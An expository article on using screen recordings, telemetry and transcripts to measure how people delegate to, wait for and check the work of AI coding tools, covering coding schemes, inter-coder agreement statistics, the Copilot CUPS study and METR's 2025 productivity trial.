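# Screen recordings and process traces as evidence of how people and AI agents divide work

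## How recorded work is turned into coded time

A process trace is a time-stamped record of how someone did a piece of work, such as a screen recording, an activity log or a saved exchange with an AI system. Industrial engineers, psychologists and medical researchers have collected such records for more than a century. They turn these records into numbers by coding, which means cutting each record into segments and labeling each segment from a written list. Researchers now use the same methods to study people who work with AI agents. Here, an agent is an AI system that takes one instruction and carries out several steps by itself, such as reading files, editing them and running commands.

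Researchers use traces because a program or report written by a person and an agent together usually does not show which of them made a given decision, how carefully anyone checked it, or how long the person waited. A coded trace can show some of this, but how far to trust it depends on the kind of trace, the coding rules, and whether two people who apply the rules assign the same codes.

### An episode of seven minutes

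Suppose an analyst has a script that adds up monthly sales by region, and she wants it to leave out refunds. She spends 50 seconds writing a prompt to an agent. The agent runs for two and a half minutes, reading three files, rewriting part of the script and testing it. She watches for the first 30 seconds and then answers email. When the agent stops, she spends 80 seconds reading the changed lines and comparing one region's total with last month's report, and finds that the script now subtracts refunds twice. She rejects the change and spends 40 seconds describing the error in a second prompt. The agent runs for another 70 seconds while she watches. She looks at one total for 30 seconds and accepts the change.

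The finished file has eleven new lines, saved under the analyst's name. Someone who opens it next month cannot tell that the agent wrote them, that the first version was wrong, that the analyst used an old report to catch the error, or that she checked the corrected version much less closely than the first. A recording of her screen would show all of this, and also that the agent was running for more than half of the seven minutes.

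### What video, telemetry and transcripts capture

Screen video comes closest to capturing the whole episode, including the email, the old report and the pauses. A viewer can see that the analyst had the changed lines on screen for 80 seconds, but has to guess whether she read them, since people leave windows open and look elsewhere. Video also misses anything away from the recorded screen, such as a phone call, a printed page or a second monitor. It takes a lot of time to use, because somebody has to watch it.

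Telemetry consists of events that software records automatically, such as clicks, edits, commands and accepted suggestions. An editor might log the analyst's seven minutes as two submitted prompts, one rejection, one acceptance and some scrolling, each with an exact time. A company can collect this from thousands of users at little extra cost, but working out what the entries mean is difficult. *Extracting Usability Information from User Interface Events* (Hilbert and Redmiles, 2000) surveys techniques for doing so, and its examples still apply. When an error message pops up, for example, the log records that a window opened but not the text of the error. Unless the software saved that text at the time, nobody can recover it afterwards.

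In their other example, a user can print with one click on a toolbar button, or can open a dialog from a menu or with a keyboard shortcut and then press OK. Four print jobs may therefore leave four entries in the log or eight, and the two logs may have no entry in common. A count of entries per session means little until someone has written rules that translate entries into actions. The survey predates agents, whose edits may also appear in the log. Unless the log has a field for who made each edit, an agent's eleven-line edit will look as if the analyst typed it in an instant.

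The transcript is the saved exchange between person and agent, including prompts, replies and the agent's actions. It preserves the exact words the analyst used to hand over the work, and her second prompt shows that she found an error and what it was. Most of her other activity is missing, as are the email and the old report. A check that finds nothing wrong is not recorded, so the 30 seconds she spent on the corrected total do not appear. If the messages have time stamps, a researcher can see a two-minute gap between the end of the first run and the second prompt, but cannot tell how much of it she spent reading, typing or away. Studies that rely on transcripts alone will therefore tend to detect checking only when it found a problem.

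Because different traces have different gaps, investigators often line up several by time. Hilbert and Redmiles describe usability laboratories at Microsoft, Apple and SunSoft that were doing this in the early 1990s. To see every use of a particular command, an investigator searched the event log for it and used the time stamps to find those moments in the video. An older system, Playback, used no camera and instead ran the logged events through the application again. This reproduced the user's actions on the screen but missed anything off it, such as a glance at a paper manual. Hilbert and Redmiles generally judged event logs excellent for measuring what people do on the computer but unproven as evidence of what they understand or feel, which researchers have to ask them about.

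### Where the methods come from

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, began timing factory jobs with a stopwatch in the 1880s. He broke each job into parts, timed them and looked for the fastest arrangement. Frank and Lillian Gilbreth were more interested in the movements themselves. They filmed workers together with a clock and described what they saw using eighteen elementary motions, which they called therbligs. These early codes already covered checking, as "inspect", and waiting, as either avoidable or unavoidable delay.

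*A Review of Clinical Workflow Studies and Methods* (Payne, Lopetegui and Yu, 2019) covers time-and-motion studies in hospitals, where the method now has its largest literature. The standard form there is continuous observation, in which an observer notes the start of every activity, either while shadowing a nurse or doctor or later from video. The main alternative is work sampling, which the statistician L. H. C. Tippett developed in British cotton mills in the 1930s. The observer notes what the worker is doing only at chosen instants. If a fraction *p* of *n* random observations find the worker waiting, *p* estimates the share of time spent waiting, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 100 observations and a true share of 30%, the standard error is about 4.6 percentage points.

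Work sampling needs little observer time, because one observer can follow several people at once. It measures rare activities poorly, since something that fills 2% of the day will appear in about two of every 100 observations. It also doesn't record durations or the order of events. The missing order is a serious limitation for studying how people divide work with an agent, because it is needed to tell whether a person checks the agent's work before accepting it.

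People can also report their own time, but Payne and colleagues collect evidence that they do it poorly. Physicians recalling how long operations had taken overestimated by 30 minutes on average compared with the surgery log, and sometimes by as much as two hours. Clinicians also tend to overstate their time with patients and understate their unproductive time. In one comparison, nurses preferred having an observer beside them to keeping the record themselves, because recording interfered with their work.

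Human-computer interaction research applied the same concerns at the scale of seconds. In 1980 Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published the keystroke-level model, which predicts how long an expert will take over a routine task at a computer. It adds up the time for pressing keys, pointing, moving the hands between keyboard and mouse, drawing, mental preparation and any system response the user has to wait for. In the analyst's episode, system response could cover up to 220 of the 420 seconds. The model has no term that fits her 80 seconds of review well, because it allows 1.35 seconds for each act of mental preparation and assumes that the expert already knows what to do.

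Screen recordings don't capture what people are thinking, but people can report their thoughts aloud as they work. In a 1980 paper on verbal reports, and later in a book, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that doing this doesn't alter the course of people's thoughts, although it may slow their work. Reports given afterward depend on memory. Asking people to explain or justify what they do changes their thinking, because it makes them consider things they would otherwise have passed over. This can distort studies of how people check work. An analyst thinking aloud may mention that a total looks too low, but if someone asks why she trusts the total, she may check it because she was asked.

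By the 1990s researchers had video, event logs and spoken comments from the same sessions and needed a common way to analyse them. Penelope Sanderson and Carolanne Fisher named this field exploratory sequential data analysis. It studies records in which the order of events carries information, using methods that look for patterns before testing hypotheses. *About sequential data analysis* (Nova, 2006) summarises a 1996 overview by the two researchers. The techniques they list range from conversation analysis and verbal protocols to Markov analysis, which estimates the probability that one activity follows another.

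Sanderson and Fisher also arranged events by how long they last. As Hilbert and Redmiles retell it, a click or keypress takes between a hundredth of a second and about a second, a turn in conversation takes longer, and a project may run for years. Long events consist of short ones, but a record of the long ones does not show the short ones inside them. Nor does a log of clicks show how the clicks add up to a task unless someone supplies the rules. Coding therefore has to get from log entries that cover fractions of a second to statements about minutes of work, such as "The analyst delegated the change to the script."

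### From a recording to a time budget

Coders can either divide a recording into bins of equal length and give each bin one label, or mark where each activity begins and ends. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, worked at a resolution of about ten seconds. According to Bakeman, Quera and Gnisci, in *Observer agreement for timed-event sequential data*, observers who mark boundaries increasingly do so at a computer, pressing a key at the onset of each activity as the recording plays. They either log the end of the activity as well or infer it. Marking boundaries follows the work more closely, but coders may then disagree about timing as well as labels. Two people may agree that the analyst reviewed the change but differ over when she began. Fixed bins remove that decision, but their edges can fall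 in the middle of an activity. A bin that holds four seconds of watching and six of reading needs a rule, such as "code the activity that fills most of the bin".

The next step is the codebook, a written list of categories with definitions and boundary rules. Most of the work goes into the boundary rules. For example, waiting is time in which a running agent holds the person up, but this definition doesn't settle whether the analyst was waiting while she answered messages. If the codebook counts all time with the agent running as waiting, she waited 220 seconds, or 52% of the episode. If it counts only the time in which she did nothing else, she waited 100 seconds, or 24%. Two studies can report very different amounts of waiting just because their boundary rules differ, so a percentage is close to meaningless without its rule.

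A codebook must also separate states, which are activities that last, such as reviewing, from events, which happen at one moment, such as rejecting a change. Coders measure the duration of states and count events. If a coder gave a half-second rejection its own ten-second bin, the rejection would take up twenty times its real length. If the coder labelled the bin by its main activity instead, the rejection would disappear from the record. The usual solution is to keep two records. The states are mutually exclusive and cover the whole session, so their shares add up to 100%, and the events are listed separately. The codebook for work with coding agents in *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) has fourteen such states and nine events.

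Coders then need training, because at first they interpret the same codebook differently. In *Bubble CPAP and oxygen for child pneumonia care in Malawi*, a time-and-motion study of hospital staff, data collection began only after the two observers passed an agreement score of 0.75, which took eight hours of practice observation. *Lag sequential analysis of offensive efficiency in women's wheelchair basketball* describes training in three stages: theory, supervised use of the coding software, and independent practice on a session outside the sample. Language models can do some of the labelling, but their codes also need to be tested for agreement with a second coder.

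Few projects have the resources for two people to code everything, so a second coder usually takes a sample. In the basketball study, the sample was 10% of the sequences. If the coders measure agreement on the same material they used to work out the rules, the score will be too high. They should take the sample after the codebook is final, code it without seeing each other's codes, and include hard passages as well as easy ones.

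The coded record then yields a time budget, the share of the session or the minutes that went to each state. With other work during the agent's runs as a state of its own, the analyst's budget looks like this:

| State | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | 90 | 21% |
| Watching the agent | 100 | 24% |
| Other work while the agent runs | 120 | 29% |
| Reviewing | 110 | 26% |

A time budget doesn't record the order of activities. To recover it, researchers count transitions, or how often each state follows each other state. The analyst's episode has seven stretches of activity and so six transitions. She went from writing a prompt to watching the agent twice, and from watching to email once and to review once. Dividing each count by the total number of departures from the starting state gives a transition probability. The probabilities of going from watching to email and from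 watching to review are both one half, but two departures are too few for these figures to be useful. Over hundreds of sessions, the same calculation can show, for instance, whether people who leave for other work come back to review the result or go straight on to the next prompt.

### Making delegation and checking visible

The four things that matter most about work with an agent are delegation, verification effort, correction loops and waiting (defined above), and none of them is directly visible. Delegation means handing a decision or an action to the AI. Verification effort is the person's own work in checking what the AI produced, which excludes asking the AI to check itself. A correction loop is a cycle in which the person rejects, reverts or repairs the AI's output and tries again for the same goal. A coder has to use an observable proxy for each of the four, and every proxy can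 mislead.

| | What the coder marks | Where it shows best | What can pass for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Each prompt, with the decision or action it hands over | Transcript | A prompt that only asks for information |
| Verification effort | Time the person spends on the changes, the output or a test | Screen video | A window left open while the person is elsewhere |
| Waiting | Time in which the agent runs and the person does nothing else | Video, with a log of when the agent starts and stops | Close supervision of the agent's steps |
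| Correction loop | A rejection, undo or repair, and all that follows until the next acceptance | Telemetry and transcript together | A change of mind about the goal |

Delegation is the easiest category to find, but coders have the most trouble judging how much each prompt delegates. "Leave out refunds" lets the agent choose the method, while "subtract column F from column D" delegates little except the typing. A count of prompts treats the two alike, so a codebook has to record what kind of decision each prompt leaves to the agent.

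Verification effort is hard to measure because reading leaves little evidence. The time the changed lines are on screen is an upper limit on the time spent reading them, but not on the time spent checking overall, because an analyst might also work out a total in her head. Actions such as running a test or opening last month's report are better evidence of checking, since people rarely do them for any other reason. These actions are worth recording separately from viewing.

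Waiting has no sharp boundary with either checking or idle time, which is any period without visible activity, whatever the cause. When the agent is running and the pointer does not move, the analyst may be following each step closely or may be away from her desk. A screen recording cannot show which. Many codebooks therefore use a label such as "watching the agent", which describes what is on the screen without specifying whether she is paying attention.

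The correction loop in the episode runs from the rejection to the acceptance and lasts 140 seconds, a third of the total. To code it, a coder has to judge that the second prompt pursues the same goal as the first, which is plain here from the wording. If the analyst had also asked for a chart in her second prompt, one coder might have seen a repair and another a new task.

### How far two coders agree

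Because coding involves judgements like these, researchers measure inter-coder agreement, the extent to which independent coders give the same segment the same code. In the example below, coders A and B each label the sixty ten-second bins in ten minutes of video as waiting, reviewing or other. The rows show A's labels and the columns show B's.

| | B: waiting | B: reviewing | B: other | A's total |
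|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: waiting | 12 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| A: reviewing | 4 | 14 | 2 | 20 |
| A: other | 0 | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| B's total | 16 | 22 | 22 | 60 |

Percent agreement is the share of bins on the diagonal, where both coders chose the same label. Here it is (12 + 14 + 20)/60 = 46/60, or 0.77. It is easy to understand, but it overstates how reliably they coded, because two people who labelled bins at random would also agree on some of them.

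Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement *P*ₒ with the agreement *P*ₑ to be expected if each coder kept to the same overall proportions but assigned labels independently of the other:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Coder A used "waiting" for 18 of 60 bins and coder B used it for 16, so by chance both would choose it in (18/60) × (16/60) = 0.08 of the bins. The same product is 0.12 for "reviewing" and 0.13 for "other". The sum, 0.34, is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is (0.77 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34), or about 0.65. The coders therefore reached about 65% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

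Krippendorff's alpha, named after Klaus Krippendorff, a scholar of communication, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha pools all 120 labels (34 waiting, 42 reviewing and 44 other) instead of giving each coder separate proportions. Two labels drawn at random from this pool would differ with probability 0.67, which is *D*ₑ. The coders differed in 14 of 60 bins, or 0.23, so alpha is 1 − 0.23/0.67, again about 0.65. The two coefficients are nearly always close when two coders have similar habits, but alpha also works with three or more coders, with missing labels, and with ordered scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard data below 0.667, a threshold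 the sixty bins narrowly miss.

The failure does not show in the time budgets. Coder A finds 30.0% waiting and coder B 26.7%, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. The difference is also 3.3 points for reviewing and zero for other. Yet the coders disagree about 14 bins, or 2 minutes and 20 seconds out of ten minutes. A coded six bins as waiting that B coded as reviewing, and B coded four as waiting that A coded as reviewing, so their waiting totals differ by only two bins. At least one coder marked waiting in 22 bins, but both marked it in only 12 of them.

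Coders can agree closely on how long each category lasted but much less on when it occurred. In *The preschool classroom linguistic environment*, which coded children's interaction with adults and with other children, the coders' durations for each category had a correlation measure above 0.97. When the researchers matched individual episodes, the average kappa was 0.66 for interaction with adults and 0.53 for interaction with peers. They regard the reliability as excellent because of the durations. That is fair for questions about totals, but not for questions that depend on timing, such as whether people check before or after they accept. Transition counts are especially sensitive to coding errors, since one bin wrongly coded as reviewing in the middle of a long wait adds two transitions that never happened.

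For this reason, specialists in observation measure several kinds of agreement. *Support System for the Assessment and Intervention During the Manual Material Handling*, a study of training for people who lift loads at work, used two kappas. The time-unit kappa measures how much of the time the coders agree, while the event-alignment kappa pairs up the episodes each coder marked and also counts those that only one coder marked. Both allow a tolerance of half a second to two seconds, so that a slightly late keypress does not count as a disagreement. *Foundations for Studying Clinical Workflow* proposes separate scores for naming, duration, timing and sequence. The sequence score uses an algorithm that biologists developed to compare proteins.

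Another weakness of kappa is that it can be low despite high agreement when one category is rare. Suppose two coders look for rejections in sixty bins. Each marks three bins, and they coincide on one. They agree on 56 of 60 bins, or 93%, but nearly all of that is agreement that no rejection occurred, and kappa is only 0.30. *Suckling and allosuckling behavior of dairy calves in indoor dam-rearing systems* reports a similar case with three observers. Agreement was poor on very short events, so the researchers dropped everything under 16 seconds. On the remaining 74 events, the observers agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was 0.21. The researchers attributed the low kappa to the imbalance between the categories. It is equally possible that the observers could not reliably detect the rare case, and kappa alone cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. *Inter-observer agreement and reliability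 assessment for observational studies* (2019) calls for continuing, explicit discussion of how time-and-motion studies assess the quality of their data. Publishing the whole table of A's labels against B's takes no extra work and lets readers see which categories the coders confuse. In the earlier example with A and B, 10 of the 14 disagreements are between waiting and reviewing, the distinction that matters for agents.

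### Why sixty bins are not sixty observations

A standard formula gives the kappa of 0.65 a margin of error of about 0.16 either way, so the true value would probably lie between 0.49 and 0.81. The formula assumes that the sixty bins are independent observations, but neighbouring bins in a recording are not. A wait of a minute and a half fills nine bins, and a coder who has decided that the analyst is waiting does not decide again every ten seconds. The six bins that A called waiting and B called reviewing may be one disagreement counted six times, all from a single minute near the end of one run when A thought the analyst was still watching and B thought she had begun to read.

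If the ten minutes contained about twelve stretches of activity, and each amounted to one judgement, the same formula would give a range from roughly 0.29 to 1, so ten minutes of double-coded video would establish very little. Cutting the recording into 600 one-second bins would shrink the apparent margin to 0.05 without adding any judgements. It is better to resample whole sessions or whole people when calculating the margin of error, and to double-code short passages from many sessions rather than one long passage. The same caution applies to findings about the work itself, because an hour of one person's recording yields 360 bins but still shows only how that person works.

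### Reactivity

Even perfectly reliable codes describe only what people did while being recorded, and being observed can change how people behave. This change is called reactivity. Its best-known form is the Hawthorne effect, named after a factory near Chicago where researchers tested changes in working conditions in the 1920s. Payne and colleagues recount that output went up whatever the researchers changed, and that later writers attributed this to the workers feeling singled out for attention. But when the economists Steven Levitt and John List re-analysed surviving data from the factory's lighting experiments in 2011, they did not find this pattern, only hints of a subtler effect.

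Observation can make people work faster or slower, depending on what they think the observer wants and what may follow from the result. Taylor's stopwatch timings helped set the pace that managers could demand, so workers had good reason to go slowly while being timed.

In recordings of work with agents, the measures of greatest interest are also the most easily distorted by the person's knowledge that she is being observed. An analyst who knows that a researcher will watch the video may read the agent's changes line by line when she would usually accept them at a glance. She may keep her email closed during the runs, so that time she would usually spend on other work becomes waiting. Her prompts may become more polite and more complete. These changes would make her look more careful and less efficient than she usually is, even if two coders agreed on every time bin.

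Telemetry that an application already collects disturbs people less, because they stop thinking about it or never knew about it, though collecting it without their knowledge raises a question of consent. Where such logs exist, researchers can use them to check whether recording changes how people work. If the analyst normally accepts a change 20 seconds after the agent stops, but takes 80 seconds on days when the camera is running, the difference roughly measures how the recording affected her work.

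## Programmers label their own recordings of work with Copilot

Research on how programmers spend their time with AI tools largely starts with *Reading Between the Lines* by Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022). It covers GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool rather than an agent. When a programmer stopped typing, Copilot showed a possible continuation in grey text, anything from the rest of a line to a whole function. She could accept it with Tab, reject it by pressing Escape or typing something else, or browse up to three alternatives.

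Copilot's telemetry recorded the time of each of these events but not what the programmer did in between. Mozannar and colleagues therefore asked programmers to watch recordings of their own sessions and label what they had been doing in each gap.

### From logged events to labelled segments

The researchers split each recording wherever Copilot displayed a suggestion or the programmer responded to one. Between a display and the response, the suggestion was on the screen and the programmer had paused. Between a response and the next display, there was no suggestion on the screen and she was typing or pausing.

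The researchers recruited 21 people through developer mailing lists in their own organisation, from student interns to senior engineers. Eleven had never used Copilot. Each participant had 20 minutes for one of eight tasks, such as adding methods to an existing class or writing tests for a function. The instructions were images, so that participants would write their own prompts instead of pasting in the task. Sessions lasted 12 minutes on average, and participants began labelling within minutes of finishing. A tool played each segment in a loop beside a button for each state, a "don't know" button and a box for custom labels. The average participant assigned 149 labels, to segments that averaged between four and five seconds.

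The buttons were labeled with the twelve states of a taxonomy called CUPS, for CodeRec User Programming States ("CodeRec" is the researchers' general term for code-recommendation tools). Acceptances and rejections of suggestions were treated as events, separate from these states.

| State | What the programmer was doing | Specific to Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying a suggestion | Thinking about and checking a suggestion, before or after accepting it | Yes |
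| Deferring thought | Accepting a suggestion without a full check, meaning to check it later | Yes |
| Waiting for a suggestion | Pausing until Copilot showed something | Yes |
| Crafting a prompt | Writing a comment or code to get a particular suggestion | Yes |
| Editing the last suggestion | Changing code just accepted from Copilot | Yes |
| Thinking about new code | Planning what to write next | No |
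| Writing new code | Typing new functionality | No |
| Editing own code | Fixing code that did not come from Copilot | No |
| Debugging or testing | Running code or writing tests | No |
| Looking up documentation | Consulting an outside source | No |
| Writing documentation | Writing comments for human readers | No |
| Not thinking | Away from the keyboard, or thinking about neither code nor suggestion | No |

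The researchers based the initial list on their own experience with Copilot, then added testing and the two documentation states after pilot sessions. In the main study, participants used the box for custom labels only three times. This is some evidence that the list was complete, though participants may have found it easier to click one of the twelve buttons than to type a label.

Programmers gave each segment exactly one label. If they had typed at any point in it, they chose a typing state, and otherwise the state that had taken up the most time. The rule tends to understate checking, because a programmer who looked over a suggestion she had just accepted and then began to write would label the whole segment as writing.

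### Where the time went

Programmers spent more time verifying suggestions than in any other state, at 22.4% of the average session. Writing new code came second at about 14%, and waiting for suggestions took 4.2%. The share spent verifying varied widely between programmers, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. With 21 people, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 16% to 28%.

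The five states specific to Copilot took up 51.5% of the average session and at least 21% of every participant's session. These percentages don't measure how much time Copilot added, because participants would have had to write more of the code themselves without it, and the study had no comparison group that did so.

The mix of tasks also affected the averages. The 2024 supplement to *Reading Between the Lines* breaks down participants' time by task. Two people who wrote simple classes, a repetitive job that suits autocomplete, spent 30% of their time verifying and 26% crafting prompts. The four who cleaned and transformed a dataset spent the most time thinking about new code (21%) and looking up documentation (16%), and verifying was not among their top three activities. A different choice of eight tasks could easily have changed the 22.4% average for verifying.

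The most common transition between different states was from writing new code to verifying a suggestion, with a probability of 0.59. Crafting a prompt was followed by verifying with a probability of 0.54 and by waiting with a probability of 0.25. If all twelve states were equally likely to come next, each would have a probability of 0.08. But part of this pattern comes from how the researchers divided the recordings. A segment of typing ends when a suggestion appears, so the next segment begins with a suggestion on the screen, and "verifying" is an obvious label for it. Programmers also often kept typing when a suggestion appeared, which Copilot logged as a rejection.

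### Accepted first, checked later

Participants labelled 61 segments as deferring thought. In one of the paper's examples, Copilot writes a class one line at a time, and one line calls a method that does not exist yet. The programmer cannot tell whether the line is right until Copilot suggests the method, so she accepts the line and carries on. Others accepted suggestions just to see them in the editor's normal colours, which are easier to read than the grey of a pending suggestion.

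When programmers accept a suggestion and defer thinking about it, the log entry looks the same as when they check it carefully first. But they later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted with deferred thought, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. Length did not explain why they deferred some suggestions and verified others, since both kinds were about equally long.

This makes the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that programmers accept, hard to interpret. Participants accepted 34% of 1,024 suggestions, but some of those acceptances only postponed the decision. Rejections are misleading too. Participants accepted only 10.7% of the suggestions that appeared while they were writing a prompt, mostly because Copilot was interrupting them before they had finished. Even so, 81% of the 59 attempts to craft a prompt ended with an accepted suggestion.

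The usual way of reading logs, which counts only the time from display to acceptance, underestimates checking time for the same reason. For suggestions accepted with deferred thought, that time averaged 3.25 seconds. In 53% of these cases the programmer verified the code immediately afterwards, and adding that time raised the average to 15.21 seconds. The median rose less, from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds, so a few long checks account for much of the increase. Even when programmers had verified a suggestion before accepting it, they checked it again 19% of the time, which raised the average from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds.

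Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the accepted suggestions that are still in the code after, say, ten minutes. GitHub has since adopted a similar measure. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, optimising for acceptance had risked favouring many short, simple suggestions, so the company now also tracks how many accepted characters programmers keep. This corrects for code that people accept and soon delete, but it doesn't show whether they checked the code they kept, because unread code also stays in the file.

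The researchers also tried to infer the states from telemetry alone, which would have made self-labelling unnecessary. They trained a model on 20 participants and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each participant. According to the supplement, the model predicted the right state 30.8% of the time, compared with 24.9% for always guessing the most common state. The telemetry may contain too little information, or the 21 programmers may have used the labels differently, making one person's labels hard to predict from the others'.

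### Adding intentions and emotions

Some CUPS labels, such as "looking up documentation", describe what a programmer is doing, while others, such as "verifying a suggestion", describe why. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. Its S-IASE model defines a state as the programmer's situation at a given moment and describes it by an intention, one or more actions, the tool that supports each action, and an emotion. A programmer who intends to resolve an error might edit the code, run it again or write a prompt, which are different actions with the same intention. The emotion scale has seven points, from extremely negative to extremely positive.

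The study had 76 participants, most of them students on university software engineering courses, though three quarters had done an internship or worked in industry. They had 25 minutes to automate GitHub account tasks in Python or work with a database in Java. The researchers put people who had rarely or never programmed with AI in a group of 14 that worked without it. The other 62 could use any assistant they liked, and most chose ChatGPT. Afterwards everyone labelled their own screen recording with a tool adapted from the Copilot study. In this version, participants set the start and end of each interval themselves, with a guideline of about 20 intervals per session.

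Wu and colleagues compared the share of each person's intervals with each label, adjusting for the task. In the AI group, the share in which people ran code was 9.6 percentage points higher, the share in which they read to understand something was 14.6 points lower, and the share in which they used a search engine was 24.6 points lower. The share in which they evaluated suggestions was 6.9 points higher, but this is nearly true by definition, since people without an assistant have few suggestions to evaluate. The AI group's average emotion rating was 0.63 points more positive.

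These are shares of intervals, not minutes, so they do not show how much time people spent on each activity. The differences may not be due to AI, because the groups already differed in experience and perhaps in skill. The study does suggest that people with an assistant checked code mainly by running it. The researchers describe participants who pasted in generated code, ran it and moved on if it seemed to work. Of the 62 people with AI, 32 finished every part of their task, but only ten got every part right. Nobody in the other group finished, so the study cannot show whether people who read more carefully would have made fewer mistakes.

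Wu and colleagues also report that emotions were steadier with AI, but their sequence analysis covers only the AI group, so it cannot support that comparison. In follow-up interviews with 14 participants, some who had done well with AI felt guilty about it. One had finished part of the Python task with ChatGPT's help and felt they had learned nothing.

### How far to trust a person's own labels

The main argument for self-labelling is that people know what they were trying to do. One participant in the 2026 study searched Google for a link that ChatGPT had already given correctly. An outside coder would probably label this as looking for information, but the participant was double-checking the answer. Another spent three minutes examining a laptop because the generated code had failed and the machine seemed the more likely cause. In a recording, this could look like setting up the computer.

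Research on web searches supports the same conclusion. For *Task Behaviors During Web Search* (2009), researchers labelled 700 search sessions themselves, then had 23 people label 252 days of their own searches. The researchers concluded that the searchers' labels were the most accurate and that outsiders found it very hard to infer the task.

The obvious weakness of these labels is that they depend on memory, although replaying the recording helps. *The validity of the stimulated retrospective think-aloud method* compared what people said while watching a replay with where their eyes had moved during the task. Their accounts of what they attended to were valid, with a low risk of invention. Eye movements can confirm that someone looked at a line of code, but not that she was checking it or meant to come back to it later.

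For that kind of label, people may infer their earlier intention from what happened next. A programmer who remembers rewriting a suggestion may label the earlier acceptance as "deferring thought", which would exaggerate the gap between the 53% and 18% editing rates. She may also prefer to say that she verified a suggestion when she barely glanced at it. The short segments in the Copilot study make this worse, since few people can remember what they were thinking during one four-second pause out of 150. Twenty longer intervals are easier to recall, but their labels would miss a two-second check.

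A second coder could confirm that someone was typing or reading a web page, but could not tell "verifying a suggestion" from "thinking about new code" when nothing on the screen was changing, so neither study reports inter-coder agreement for the participants' labels. Because each participant labeled only their own session, differences in the time recorded for each activity may come from how people worked or from how they understood the labels. When Wu and colleagues asked participants to confirm the final categories, 15 of the 20 who replied strongly agreed with them. The other five had sometimes been unsure of their own intentions.

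Independent measurements could help with part of the problem. *Towards Decoding Developer Cognition in the Age of AI Assistants* (2025) proposes collecting CUPS labels and physiological data from the same sessions. Researchers could also have outside coders label the visible states, as they did in the trial by Becker and colleagues, and ask the programmer only about the rest.

Recording still poses a privacy risk when participants label their own work, because the researchers collect the video. Participants in the Copilot study worked on a virtual machine set up for the study, which kept their own files and messages out of the working environment. In the 2026 study, people could work on their own computers and had to record the full screen. Wu and colleagues released anonymised results but withheld the data that could identify participants.

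### Which states survive the move to agents

Autocomplete is no longer the main form of AI help with programming. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. JetBrains also asked how developers had produced their code in the previous month, and *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports average shares of 47% written entirely by agents, 38% written by the developer with some AI help and 27% written by hand. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose ranges.

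Cutting a recording at each suggestion works poorly for agents. An agent may run for minutes without any response from the programmer and then present changes to many files at once, so the log would yield a few long segments with a lot of activity in each. Intervals that the coder sets, as in the 2026 study, work better for agents.

Several CUPS states carry over with little change to the agent codebook by Qiao and colleagues, which has states for writing prompts, writing code by hand, viewing web resources and testing on the command line. "Waiting for a suggestion" is closest to "monitoring execution", though the latter may include supervising the agent. Checking is now spread over several states, including reviewing the agent's output and viewing the source code or the running application, though the coders do not count time spent viewing code as checking.

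Checking probably takes more of the programmer's effort with an agent than with autocomplete. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared Copilot with an agent in *Code with Me or for Me?* They expect the share spent on checking to exceed the 22.4% found in the earlier study, but could not measure it separately with their data.

The agent codebook has no counterpart to thinking about new code or deferring thought, since neither is visible on a screen. Losing deferral is more serious because a recording can't distinguish a programmer who plans to review code later from one who never will. If a programmer accepts an agent's changes to a dozen files and plans to read them later, her recording looks the same, until she opens them again, as that of someone who never intends to read them.

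## METR's trial and its 143 labelled hours

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers, most of whom used a code editor with a built-in agent. The trial became known for finding that the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had saved them 20% of their time. The tools have changed so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date. The screen recordings are still useful because paid labellers coded 143 hours of them and METR published the labellers' instructions.

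### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were old and large, with a mean of 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned the tasks to two groups. Developers could use any AI tool or none on 136 tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. METR paid them $150 an hour.

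Most of the developers chose Cursor as their code editor, usually with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of the tasks that allowed AI and its chat in 48%.

Fixing the list of tasks in advance avoids a problem with counting lines of code or finished tasks. Those counts can go up just because AI writes wordier code or because people split their work into smaller pieces. The trial compared time instead, using each developer's own report of active time on a task, including changes after another developer had reviewed it. The estimate comes from a regression:

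log *T* = α + β*A* + δ log *F* + ε

*T* is the time the task took, *A* is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if it did not, *F* is the forecast without AI, and ε is what the other terms leave unexplained. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1, which came to 19%. Dividing the average time with AI by the average without it gives an increase of 34%, which is too high because the tasks that allowed AI were by chance somewhat harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106.

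Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers, who predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. Surveying any of these groups, even the developers who did the work, would therefore have given the wrong direction for the effect.

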